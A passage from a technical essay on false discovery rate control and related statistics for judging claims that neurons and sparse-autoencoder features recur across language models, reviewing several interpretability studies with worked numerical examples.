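An FDR of 5 percent does not mean that each accepted match has a 5 percent chance of being false. The strongest matches bring the average down, and those just inside the threshold are more doubtful. Efron measures this with the local false discovery rate, the probability that a unit with score $z$ has no real counterpart:

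$$\text{fdr}(z)=\frac{\pi_0 f_0(z)}{f(z)}$$

Here $f_0$ is the density of scores among units without counterparts, and $f$ is the density among all units. The ordinary FDR is roughly the average of the local rate over all accepted scores.

Efron illustrates the calculation with a study of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. Seventeen genes had scores between 3.1 and 3.3, and 2.68 would be expected there by chance alone, so about 16 percent of the 17 were probably false. In this study, the local rate at a threshold was about twice the average rate beyond it. BH at 10 percent accepted 60 genes, while Efron's preferred limit, a local rate of at most 20 percent, accepted 51. He calls that limit subjective and justifies it by the effort investigators would waste on false leads.

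The difference can be much larger. Suppose BH accepts 1,253 neurons with p-values up to 0.00064, and 1,200 of them have p-values below half that value. We would expect about 31 false matches in each half of the range by chance. That is under 3 percent of the 1,200, but about 59 percent of the 53 closest to the threshold. A catalogue of universal neurons should therefore list each neuron's p-value or local false discovery rate.

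### The threshold depends on the other units

Whether BH accepts a unit depends partly on the other p-values in the test. If the researcher adds ten units with p-values of 0.0001 to the ten in the table, BH also accepts the unit with a p-value of 0.034. If the ten extra units have p-values above 0.8 instead, BH accepts only two of the original ten. Leaving in dead features, which each have a p-value of 1, makes the test stricter for all the live ones.

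Benjamini and Yekutieli show this with a study of 35 outcomes, in three groups, for children exposed to low levels of lead. When they ran BH on each group separately, the p-value thresholds were 0.02, 0.004 and 0.016. When they ran it on all 35 outcomes together, the threshold was 0.012. The same nine outcomes passed either way, but a p-value of 0.015 in the first group would have passed in the separate analysis and failed in the combined one.

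The correlation a neuron needs also depends on how many neurons BH accepts. With 10,000 independent samples and independent candidates, Fisher's formula gives a correlation cutoff of 0.068 if BH accepts only one neuron of GPT-2 medium, 0.057 if it accepts 1,253, and 0.050 if it accepts half of them. A neuron whose best correlation is 0.055 would fail in the second case and pass in the third, even if neither it nor its counterpart had changed. Two universal fractions at the same FDR can therefore have different minimum correlations.

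### Single layers and hand-picked examples

Controlling the FDR across a whole model does not control it in each layer. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. At a p-value threshold of 0.00064, chance would produce up to 2.6 false matches per layer on average. If BH accepts 200 matches in one layer and four in another, about 1 percent of the 200 are likely to be false, but more than half of the four might be.

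Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference*, found this problem in brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children, measured at 15,443 locations. When applied to the whole brain at the 10 percent level, BH accepted 198 locations, nine of them in the back half. When applied to each half separately, it accepted 281 in the front and none in the back. The combined analysis had been too strict for the front and too lenient for the back.

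A researcher who wants to make claims about individual layers should therefore run BH on each layer. Efron shows that separate analyses at the same $q$ also keep the overall FDR close to or below $q$, provided each is large enough to expect a reasonable number of acceptances. With Bonferroni, by contrast, correcting two halves of the units separately doubles the permitted error rate. Small layers are still a problem for BH because the estimated false share becomes noisy. Efron suggests having at least ten expected cases beyond the threshold, which keeps the typical error of the estimate to about 30 percent.

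Hand-picking is riskier, because the choice may be related to the errors. Suppose a researcher looks through 1,253 accepted neurons, 63 of them false, and picks the 50 that are easiest to interpret. The guarantee doesn't limit how many of those 50 are false. Picking might lower the share of false matches if neurons with clear meanings are more likely to recur. But it might also raise that share, because a neuron that fires throughout one document can look easy to interpret, since all its strongest examples concern the same subject, and such neurons are also prone to chance matches.

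The researcher can test the chosen neurons again on new text. With only 50 neurons to test, 19 shuffles would be enough for BH to accept all of them at 5 percent, if each neuron's real score exceeded all its shuffled scores. The researcher would still have to search all 98,304 candidates for each neuron, but a shuffle would take about a two-thousandth of the computation needed to shuffle the whole model.

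Outside evidence can legitimately make a match more credible. In an example from Efron, a gene has a 40 percent chance of being a false lead when 90 percent of genes have no effect. If investigators had already put that gene's chance of having no effect at 50 percent, the same result would leave about a 7 percent chance of a false lead. A neuron that earlier studies had found in other models might deserve similar treatment, as long as the researcher didn't use the new matches to decide which neurons qualified.

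### Units that fail the test

A unit whose match BH does not accept may still have a counterpart. In the prostate cancer study, Efron estimated that about 422 genes had real effects, but only 51 met his limit on the local false discovery rate. He expected a repeat of the study to produce a list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first.

Matching studies that use too little text could have the same problem. Two such studies might each report a few hundred universal neurons but have very few in common. This would look like evidence against universality even if every neuron they reported had a real counterpart.

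To show that a neuron has no close counterpart, a researcher needs an upper limit on its similarity to every candidate, which a large sample of text can provide. If a neuron's best correlation in another model is 0.10, with a margin of error of 0.02 that accounts for searching over many candidates, no single neuron there correlates with it at 0.5 on that kind of text. A combination of several neurons might still match it, and a third copy of the model might contain a close match.

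## How do reported match counts compare with counts under a null?

A researcher who has only a count of matches can still estimate how many are false. They run the same matching on data shuffled to remove any real correspondence, then compare the number of matches that still appear with the original count. This takes far fewer shuffles than computing a p-value for every unit.

### Dividing null matches by observed matches

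Let $R(t)$ be the number of units whose match score is at least $t$ in the real data, and $V_0(t)$ the average number that reach $t$ in the null runs. The estimated FDR at a cutoff of $t$ is

$$\widehat{\text{FDR}}(t)=\frac{V_0(t)}{R(t)}$$

If 1,000 units score at least 0.5 in the real data and 20 do so after shuffling, about 2 percent of the 1,000 matches are probably false. Like BH, this estimate is somewhat too cautious, because it assumes that no unit has a counterpart. Choosing the lowest cutoff with an acceptable estimate is equivalent to running BH on pooled p-values, so it has the same weakness of ignoring that some units are more prone to chance matches than others.

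The method is standard in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, where it is called target–decoy search. A mass spectrometer measures the fragments of a peptide (a short piece of protein), and software searches a database for the peptide that best explains them. As in a matching study, there is nearly always a best match, even if it is a poor one. Researchers therefore add decoys to the database, such as real sequences written backwards, which should not occur in the sample. If 5,000 measurements match real peptides above some score and 50 match decoys above the same score, about 50 of the 5,000 are probably wrong.

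The estimate is right only if false matches are as likely to land on a decoy as on a wrong real peptide. If the decoys look less plausible than real peptides, too few matches land on them and the estimated error rate is too low. Likewise, null matches between units have to be as common as the false matches in the real data and score as high.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example of nulls that were too easy to reject. The test links an SAE feature to a token if that token comes next more than four times as often when the feature is active as in general. The nulls included random directions, scrambled features and features that almost never fire. None of the 16 nulls passed, which suggests an error rate near zero.

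The researchers then removed strongly linked features from the language model one at a time and checked whether it got worse at predicting the linked token in particular. It did for 45 percent of the features, compared with 0.5 percent of equally active control features. The test therefore found something real, but many accepted features failed in a way that none of the nulls imitated. (Removing a feature can also miss a real effect, so the other 55 percent are not necessarily false.)

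Nulls are more conclusive when they pass than when they fail, because a pass shows that the test is bad. The same paper examined a rule for accepting a proposed mapping between the activations of two Pythia models, and the rule accepted 12 of 20 nulls. A mapping could pass on either of two scores, and one of them, CKA, doesn't depend on the mapping, so it stayed the same when the researchers rotated the mapping at random.

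### Matching without a cutoff

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted matching neurons without a correlation cutoff. They count two neurons in different models as a match if each is the one most highly correlated with the other, and they call these matches Rosetta Neurons.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
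| A2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A1 and B1 match, with a correlation of 0.80. A2 also correlates best with B1, at 0.60, but the two don't match because B1 correlates better with A1. A3 and B3 match with a correlation of only 0.08, because neither correlates better with any other candidate.

Dravid and colleagues applied this rule to pairs of language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, using about 10 million tokens of text. They averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared, because the models split text into tokens differently. They also matched vision models with image generators.

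The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. Over that range, the number of matches would increase 7 to 15 times, and the fraction of neurons that are universal would fall to between a seventh and a third of its value in the smallest model.

The rule does not protect against chance by itself. Suppose that two models have $M$ neurons each and that all the correlations between them are independent random numbers. Two neurons match if their correlation is the highest of the $2M-1$ in its row and column of the table, so the expected number of matches is

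$$\frac{M^2}{2M-1}\approx\frac{M}{2}$$

About half of all neurons would have a match in pure noise.

Dravid and colleagues measured the actual chance level by shuffling the text or image positions in one model of each pair and matching the neurons again, three times per pair. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. This is far below half of the neurons, so the chance correlations were clearly not independent. The count is probably this low because neurons within a model correlate with each other. Many then share the same best match in the other model, and that neuron can belong to only one pair.

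Dravid and colleagues plot the observed counts but don't give the numbers, so we can only put an upper limit on the ratio of null to observed matches. For each pairing of an image generator with OpenCLIP, a vision model trained on images and captions, they drew five separate samples of 100 Rosetta Neurons. Each pairing must therefore have had at least 500 matches. With 20 to 100 matches after shuffling, the estimated false discovery rate is at most 4 to 20 percent.

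The share of matches expected under the null is probably lower for the larger models. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, and even if matches grew only as the square root of the number of neurons, they would nearly quadruple over that range. If the smallest pair had 500 matches, the largest would have about 1,900, and 100 null matches would be about 5 percent of them.

Chance matches also can't explain the growth. Suppose the count rose from 500 to 5,000 while the number of neurons grew 50-fold, so the count scaled as the number of neurons to the power 0.59. Subtracting 100 chance matches from both counts would raise the power to 0.64, still well below 1.

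As a second control, Dravid and colleagues matched untrained networks. In three runs with different random weights, they found few matches, again with no systematic growth. These networks processed the same inputs in the same order, so shared inputs and network structure are not enough to produce many matches. But this control is less suitable for estimating an FDR, because an untrained neuron has little in common with a trained neuron that lacks a counterpart.

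The shuffled counts may not represent the false matches well either. Dravid and colleagues shuffled single positions instead of whole documents, which makes chance correlations too small. But a rule without a cutoff depends only on which correlations are highest, so it's unclear whether shuffling single positions produces too many matches or too few.

A bigger problem is that the rule could accept many weakly related pairs. Over 10 million tokens, most neurons probably have weak but real correlations with many neurons in the other model. Suppose 10,000 neurons in each model had no close counterpart, and the weak correlations among them behaved like independent random numbers. About 5,000 neurons in each model would still have a mutual best match. Shuffling destroys these weak correlations, so the shuffled count would not include those pairs. Adding a minimum correlation to the rule would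 remove most of these pairs.

Another check is whether the matches recur on different data. Dravid and colleagues matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2, another vision model, once on real images and once on generated ones. The generated images gave about 93 percent as many matches, and about 80 percent of the matches found with either set appeared in both. These figures imply that about 14 percent of the matches found with real images were missing with generated ones. Some of that loss may reflect real differences between the two kinds of images.

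### Subtracting a baseline

Gurnee and colleagues used excess correlation, which also compares real scores with a baseline but doesn't give an error rate. An error rate depends on how often a neuron without a counterpart would exceed its baseline by the same amount, which depends on how much the null scores vary.

Suppose that in GPT-2 medium, the excess correlations of neurons without counterparts were normally distributed around zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a cutoff of 0.5 would be five standard deviations above zero, and we would expect 0.03 false matches among the 98,304 neurons. With a standard deviation of 0.2, we would expect about 610, nearly half of the 1,253 neurons that passed. Each neuron's excess correlation would be the same in both cases.

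A null count would require one more step. The researcher would replace each of the other models' layers with a randomly rotated copy, find each neuron's best correlation with that copy, subtract its best correlation with a second, independently rotated copy, and average the difference over the four models as before. Dividing the number of neurons above 0.5 by 1,253 would then estimate the FDR. To keep the estimate at or below 5 percent, at most 62 neurons could pass. The number passing would probably be close to zero, because two random rotations of the same layer should give similar best correlations.

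However, a match that is false by this standard may still reflect a real correlation, because the rotated copy processes the same text in the same order. The resulting FDR would be the share of accepted neurons that match no better than they would match a random mixture of neurons. To estimate the share due to chance, the researcher would have to shuffle the text.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs come from statistical variable selection, where a researcher wants to know which of many features help predict an outcome. Each feature gets a knockoff, an artificial copy that serves as a decoy. The copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but the researcher generates it without using the outcome.

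The researcher then fits one model that predicts the outcome from all the features and all the knockoffs. If $\beta_j$ is the weight that the model gives to feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of its knockoff, the score of the feature is

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

If the feature adds nothing to what the other features reveal about the outcome, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with scores of $-t$ or lower therefore estimates how many useless features have scores of $t$ or higher. The knockoff+ rule uses this to choose the lowest cutoff that keeps the estimated FDR at or below $q$:

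$$\tau=\min\left\{t>0:\ \frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\max\left(1,\ \#\{j:W_j\ge t\}\right)}\le q\right\}$$

This is again a null count divided by an observed count. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the rule selects either no features or at least $1/q$ features, which is ten at an FDR of 10 percent.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the rule to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation over 4,096 sentences, and the rule selected 129 of them at a target FDR of 10 percent.

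The cutoff was 0.158. Enkhbayar doesn't report how many features scored −0.158 or lower, but the formula implies there were 11. With 12, the estimated FDR would have been 13/129, or 10.1 percent, which is too high. With 10 or fewer, the cutoff would have been lower. The estimated FDR is therefore 12/129, or 9.3 percent, which means about 12 false selections.

This study tests whether features are associated with a sentiment label, not whether they have counterparts in another model. A feature could recur in every model and be unrelated to sentiment. The study is useful because it applies formal FDR control to SAE features, and its weaknesses would also matter in a matching study.

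The main weakness is that Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution with the same averages and correlations as the features, although SAE activations are far from Gaussian. The guarantee requires that swapping a feature with its knockoff leave the joint distribution of all the data unchanged. One of the selected features is zero on all but 5.2 percent of inputs, whereas a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. A feature and its knockoff are therefore easy to tell apart, and the real FDR could be above or below 10 percent. Enkhbayar mentions the Gaussian approximation in the abstract but later claims to make no assumption of normality.

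Keeping only the 512 most active features doesn't bias the selection among them, because Enkhbayar chose them without using the labels. But it limits the conclusion to 1.6 percent of the SAE and leaves out rare features, which might include some of the clearest signs of sentiment. It also means the test checks whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511, not beyond all the others in the SAE, so some features may be selected only because they correlate with ones that Enkhbayar left out.

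Knockoffs are generated randomly, and Enkhbayar used a single seed. Another seed would probably give a somewhat different selection. Repeating the procedure with, say, 20 seeds would show how many of the 129 features are selected nearly every time.

Enkhbayar takes the result to show that about 75 percent of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations, but features can go unselected for other reasons. If two features carry the same information about sentiment, neither adds much to the other, so the rule may select neither. The knockoffs may also have been too similar to the original features to reveal real differences. Enkhbayar's method adds the same amount of independent variation to every knockoff, and that amount has to be tiny if any of the features are nearly redundant.

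Some of the features the paper did not select appear to be informative. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. Uninformative features should have positive and negative scores about equally often, so the surplus of at least 152 positive scores must come mostly from informative features. About 117 of the 129 selected features are probably informative, which leaves around 35 informative features among those not selected. This is a rough estimate, and it depends on the knockoffs being valid.

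Enkhbayar also reports that the average score of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute value of the other scores, and takes this as evidence of a real separation. But these features were selected for their high scores. If all 512 scores were normally distributed noise, selecting the highest quarter would still give a ratio of about 2.

A matching study could use the same idea with a single shuffle. For each unit, the researcher would subtract the best match score after shuffling from the best score before it, then apply the knockoff+ rule to the differences. A unit without a counterpart would be equally likely to have a positive or a negative difference, as long as the shuffle moves whole documents or context windows.

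For GPT-2 medium, this would take hours instead of months. The exact guarantee would not hold, because near-duplicate units tend to have differences with the same sign. But the researcher would get a reasonable estimate of the FDR and could repeat the shuffle a few times to see how much the list of matches changes.

### How would the universal fraction change?

Few studies, if any, report the universal fraction of the same units before and after Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used BH for a different question, testing whether clusters of neurons within a network are more important or more coherent than random groups. BH lowered the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which implies that at least half of the tests passed.

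The closest evidence on similarity between models concerns whole models. You et al. applied the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction at 5 percent to 204 pairs of vision and language models. When they compared only which inputs were related, all 204 pairs passed. Every p-value was therefore at most 0.05, and the same pairs would have passed at that cutoff without the correction.

You and colleagues also tested stricter measures, which give less credit to a link between two inputs if its length differs between the models. In the strictest version, a difference of just 0.01 percent removes almost two-thirds of the credit. By this measure, 89.7 percent of pairs passed in the comparison of nearest neighbours, and 40.2 percent (82 pairs) passed in the comparison of the global network of links. With 82 pairs passing, the BH cutoff was a p-value of about 0.02, so any pair with a p-value between 0.02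 and 0.05 would have passed only without the correction.

Even in these tests, the share of pairs that passed is a weak indicator of how similar the models were. At a less strict setting, the similarity scores fell below 6 percent of their original level, but at least 98.5 percent of pairs still passed.

For individual units, switching from a fixed cutoff to FDR control could raise or lower the fraction counted as universal. In a hypothetical example, two studies each test 10,000 units, and 500 units in each reach a correlation of 0.5. The first study uses a long, varied text. The second uses a short text, and many of its units fire in only a few documents.

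| Cutoff | Study 1: observed | Study 1: null | Study 1: estimated FDR | Study 2: observed | Study 2: null | Study 2: estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 150 | 5% | 6,000 | 5,500 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 160 | 8 | 5% |

At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, both studies report a universal fraction of 5 percent. An FDR of 5 percent allows a lower cutoff of 0.1 in the first study, which raises its universal fraction to 30 percent, but requires a higher cutoff of 0.8 in the second, which reduces its fraction to 1.6 percent.

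The GPT-2 medium study by Gurnee and colleagues is probably more like the first, because it used so much text. FDR control without a minimum correlation would accept far more than the 1,253 neurons that passed the study's cutoff.

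## What must be controlled when a feature has to match in several models?

A researcher who compares one model with four others gets four match scores for each unit. The unit could count as universal if it matches in at least one other model, in at least a chosen number $u$ of them, in all of them, or on average. These are different claims, and a procedure that controls errors for one may not control them for another.

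### Four rules for the same scores

The table applies the rules to five invented neurons, with $u=3$. A neuron matches in a model if its excess correlation there is at least 0.5, and it passes on average if the mean of its four excess correlations is at least 0.5.

| Neuron | Excess correlations | Mean | At least one | At least three | All four | On average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.375 | yes | no | no | no |
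| 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.525 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.525 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.475 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The universal fraction is 100, 60, 20 or 60 percent, depending on the rule. Neuron 3 passes the averaging rule even though the fourth model has nothing like it, because its two strong matches raise the average. Neuron 4 also matches in three models but fails the averaging rule.

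Gurnee and colleagues used the average, but few of their universal neurons can resemble neuron 3, because the gap between a universal neuron's highest and lowest best correlations averaged only 0.105. (The gap averaged 0.049 for all neurons, but a neuron with no close match anywhere also has a small gap.)

If a neuron's baseline is about the same in every model, a pattern like neuron 3's gives a gap of about 0.8. At most 13 percent of the 1,253 universal neurons could have a gap that wide, because a larger share would raise the average gap above 0.105 even if all the others had no gap. The real share is probably far smaller.

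The first version of Nandan and colleagues' paper makes a separate list for each pair of models, while a version from November 2025 requires an average excess correlation above 0.5 across all four pairs. In the table above, separate comparisons would give 13 matches out of 20, or 65 percent, and 60 percent of the neurons would pass the average rule. With other scores, more could pass the average rule.

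The average share of neurons that match in separate comparisons still limits how many can match in all the copies or in at least one. If the average is 5.71 percent, as in the first version's final checkpoint, at most 5.71 percent can match in all four copies. Between 5.71 and 22.8 percent match in at least one, and the upper figure applies only if no neuron matches in more than one copy. The later version reports a universal fraction under 5 percent at 80,000 training steps, while the first reports 4.74 percent at 100,000. Because the checkpoints differ, these figures don't isolate the effect of changing the definition.

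### Testing for matches in at least *u* models

Benjamini and Heller introduced a suitable test in *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses* (2008). The null hypothesis for "at least $u$ of $m$" is that the unit has real counterparts in at most $u-1$ of the $m$ models. *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* (Dickhaus, Heller and colleagues, 2021) gives a genetic example. Each study tests whether a genetic variant is associated with a trait, and the researcher wants variants associated with it in several studies.

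The simplest version of the test uses the Bonferroni correction. The researcher sorts a unit's $m$ p-values from lowest to highest and computes

$$p^{u/m}=(m-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

with a maximum of 1. For a neuron with p-values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.30 in four models, this gives:

| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 4 × 0.001 | 0.004 |
| At least two | 3 × 0.002 | 0.006 |
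| At least three | 2 × 0.004 | 0.008 |
| All four | 1 × 0.30 | 0.30 |

The third row uses a factor of 2 because the neuron may have real counterparts in only two of the four models. The p-values for those two models can be arbitrarily low. For three of the four p-values to be at or below 0.004, at least one of the other two must also be that low. The probability of that is at most 2 × 0.004, even if the four p-values depend on each other.

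For a single neuron, the researcher can test the claims in order and stop at the first failure. At the 5 percent level, this neuron passes the first three, so the researcher can be 95 percent confident that it has counterparts in at least three models. The p-value of 0.30 doesn't show that the fourth model lacks a counterpart.

A neuron's average score across the other models is harder to test. A researcher could shuffle the first model's inputs, recompute the average, and repeat this many times to get a p-value. But each shuffle breaks the link to all the other models at once, so the null hypothesis is that none of them contains a counterpart to the neuron. A low p-value therefore supports only the claim that at least one of them does, however high the average is.

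For a whole model, the researcher chooses $u$, computes one partial conjunction p-value per unit, and applies BH to the list. Accepting 1,253 neurons of GPT-2 medium at an FDR of 5 percent requires at least 1,569 shuffles per comparison for "all four", but about 6,300 for "at least one", because the factor in the formula makes the lowest possible p-value four times as high for the same number of shuffles.

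Dickhaus and colleagues warn that this standard approach can be extremely conservative. If a neuron has no counterpart in any of four models and the comparisons are independent, the probability that its p-value for "all four" is at or below 0.05 is $0.05^4$, or about 0.000006. BH allows for a probability of 0.05, so it guards against many more false matches than would occur when most neurons have no counterpart anywhere.

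Their remedy is to first discard units with high partial conjunction p-values, then correct only for the rest. The remaining p-values must be divided by the selection threshold to account for the first step. Suppose 2,000 of the 98,304 neurons have a p-value of at most 0.05 for "all four". Dividing by 0.05 makes each p-value 20 times as high, but BH now corrects for only 2,000 tests, about a 49th as many. A neuron can then pass with an original p-value about 2.5 times as high as before.

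### Why not combine the lists?

Controlling the FDR in each pair of models and keeping only the units that appear on every list can produce a list with a larger share of errors than the original lists, even though the requirement is stricter. Dravid and colleagues intersected lists of mutual best matches, without FDR control, to find neurons shared by more than two model families.

Suppose two lists each contain 100 units, of which 5 are false matches, and 20 units appear on both. A joint match is false if either of its two matches is false. If all the false matches on both lists are among the 20 shared units, and no unit is a false match on both lists, then 10 of the 20 joint matches are false.

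This worst case would be very unlikely in a large study with independent errors. Accepting 100 of 98,304 neurons at an FDR of 5 percent requires p-values of at most about 0.00005. Even if all 95 neurons with real counterparts in the first model had none in the second, the expected number of them matching there by chance would be only about 0.005.

A more realistic danger is that the same unit matches falsely in more than one model. A neuron in model A might be active in only one document, and models B and C might each have a neuron that responds to something else in that document. A's neuron would then match in both by accident. If the same 5 units were false on both lists, they would make up 25 percent of the 20 shared units.

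The partial conjunction test avoids the problem by using a stricter threshold. With two models, a unit's p-value for the joint claim is the higher of its two p-values. To accept 20 units, BH requires each one's joint p-value to be at most $0.05\times20/N$, where $N$ is the number of units tested. The threshold for each separate list was $0.05\times100/N$, five times as high.

Merging the lists is also unsafe if the claim is that a feature matches in at least one model. Four lists might each contain the same 95 real matches and 5 different false ones. The merged list would have 115 units, 20 of them false, so 17 percent of it would be false, compared with 5 percent of each original list.

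### Adding more seeds

Adding models can only raise the share of units found in at least one other model and can only lower the share found in all of them, because each model is another chance for a unit to be found or to be missing.

Paulo and Belrose measured the first of these effects by training seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. They matched all 36 pairs and counted the features in each SAE that had no counterpart in the other eight. On average, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one SAE. The other 65 percent had a counterpart in at least one of the other eight, compared with 42 percent when they searched only one other SAE.

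The two figures together reveal how unevenly features recur. If a feature reappears in each new SAE with probability $p$, independently, then for $m$ other SAEs

$$P(\text{found somewhere})=1-(1-p)^m,\qquad P(\text{found everywhere})=p^m$$

The table compares two extreme possibilities with the result for eight other SAEs, assuming that 42 percent is typical of all pairs.

| | Found in no other SAE | Found in all eight |
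|---|---|---|
| Every feature has a 42 percent chance each time | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 42 percent always reappear, the rest never do | 58% | 42% |
| Nine-seed experiment | about 35% | at most 39% |

The limit of 39 percent follows from the other two figures, because features match in 3.36 of the eight SAEs on average, and the 65 percent that match at all each account for at least one match. The observed 35 percent lies well between the extremes, so the SAEs probably contain some features that almost never recur and others that recur only sometimes.

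The number of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds. A power law plus a constant fitted the decline significantly better than a power law alone. This suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many SAEs they trained, although nine seeds are few for such an extrapolation.

Chance matches can also raise the share of features found in at least one SAE. If a lenient rule gave an unrelated feature a 5 percent chance of matching in each of eight SAEs, 34 percent of unrelated features would match in at least one. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because a cosine of 0.7 is far above the chance level for these SAEs.

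### Estimating how often each feature recurs

Gerasimov and colleagues estimate each feature's probability of reappearing, rather than testing whether it reappears "somewhere" or "everywhere". For each feature in one anchor SAE, chosen from their 96, they calculate the share of the other 95 that contain a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This share averaged about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

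More seeds make this estimate more precise without biasing it. For a feature that reappears half the time, the standard error is 0.18 with eight other SAEs and 0.05 with 95. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs. Requiring it to reappear in all 95 SAEs would be much stricter, since a feature with a 99 percent chance of reappearing in each one would pass only 38 percent of the time.

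Sorting features into stable and unstable is less reliable with few seeds. For *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs with 8,192 features each on Pythia-70M. They called a feature stable if it matched in both other SAEs, unstable if it matched in neither, and left the rest unlabelled. A feature that reappears half the time therefore has a 25 percent chance of being called stable and the same chance of being called unstable.

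In the sparsest SAEs, 64 percent of features were stable after training on a billion tokens, meaning that they matched in both of the other SAEs. The other reported figures imply that roughly one in seven matched in only one and about 20 percent matched in neither. The universal fraction would therefore be 64 percent if a feature had to match in both other SAEs, and close to 80 percent if it had to match in at least one.

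Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in their own SAE were more likely to be stable. They also trained five SAEs on half as much data to see whether the small number of seeds mattered. When they labelled features as stable or unstable using four other SAEs instead of two, the probability that a random stable feature was more crowded than a random unstable one rose from 0.812 to 0.857. One would expect this increase if the extra seeds removed features that had landed in either group by luck.

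Both this study and the nine-seed experiment gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes the seeds easier to match. Features "found everywhere" were therefore found in every run with the same data order, and the share of such features might be lower if the order also varied.

### Comparisons that share a reference model

When Gurnee and colleagues compared one copy of GPT-2 medium with four others, all four scores for a neuron depended on the same activations in the reference copy. If that neuron fired in an unusual document, it could match neurons in several of the other copies by chance. Four low p-values are then weaker evidence than four from independent experiments.

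Some ways of combining p-values, such as Fisher's method, which multiplies them, assume that they are independent. In the extreme case where the four other models are identical, a neuron with a p-value of 0.01 in one has the same p-value in all of them. Fisher's method would combine these into a p-value of 0.000012, although the evidence is no stronger than a single 0.01. The Bonferroni correction for a match in at least one model gives 0.04, which is cautious but valid.

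The choice of reference also determines which units a study can find. A neuron that recurs in four copies but is missing from the reference is not counted. Paulo and Belrose used every SAE as the reference in turn, and Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their main analysis with five different references to see how much the results varied.

Rotating the reference doesn't make the comparisons independent. The 36 pairs in the nine-seed experiment come from only nine SAEs, and one unusual SAE would affect eight of them. A standard error calculated as if the pairs were 36 separate experiments would probably be too small. Leaving out one SAE at a time, along with its eight comparisons, would give a more realistic estimate.

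## Does a statistically significant match show that two features are the same?

A statistically significant match does not show that two features are the same. A low p-value is evidence against one particular null hypothesis, and two different features can easily produce a low p-value. To claim that two features are the same, a researcher has to say which properties should match (their directions, their activity or their effects on the model's output) and how closely.

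### What each null rules out

| Null | A low p-value counts against | What could still explain the match |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled documents | Chance overlap between two firing patterns | Any real relationship, however weak |
| Randomly rotated layer | A match no better than with a random mixture of neurons | Two specialised neurons that respond to related things |
| Untrained network | Scores that arise from the architecture, the inputs and the matching method alone | Different features that both models learned from similar data |
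| Activations shuffled among occurrences of the same token | Two units that have only the current token in common | Other shared context, such as the topic or the position in the text |

The fur detector and the dog body detector that Olah and colleagues describe would probably pass the first three tests, because they are specialised, result from training, and fire together far more often than expected by chance.

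The fourth null matters for language models because many units respond to particular words. Suppose "bank" makes up 1 percent of the words in a text, half the time in the financial sense and half in the river sense. Unit A activates at 3 for the financial sense, 1 for the river sense and 0 for all other words. Unit B is the same, but with the values for the two senses swapped. The units' correlation is 0.60, although they rank the two senses in opposite order.

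Shuffling documents would bring the correlation close to zero, so the match would look highly significant. If the researcher instead shuffles B's activations only among the occurrences of "bank", the typical correlation is 0.80. The observed 0.60 is lower than that, so the p-value is close to 1. (Two units that respond equally to every "bank" would also get a p-value of 1, because this shuffle wouldn't change anything. They are a good match, but only as detectors of a word.)

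Features that respond to a word regardless of its meaning seem to be common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in SAEs for GPT-2, 18 to 32 percent of the active features in each layer do not distinguish between the senses of a word. One feature fired about equally for both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell".

*SharedSAE* comes close to controlling for shared words. Four language models had 52 to 60 of the 128 features selected at each position in common, whether positions were grouped by token frequency, token type or place in the text. When the researchers swapped features with others that fire about equally often, the overlap was about 3 features. Similar firing rates therefore can't explain the result, but token identity still could, because each group contains many different tokens.

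Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable across seeds, yet automatic descriptions of those features could score highly. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, and it can't replace a test of whether the feature recurs.

### Testing for a minimum correlation

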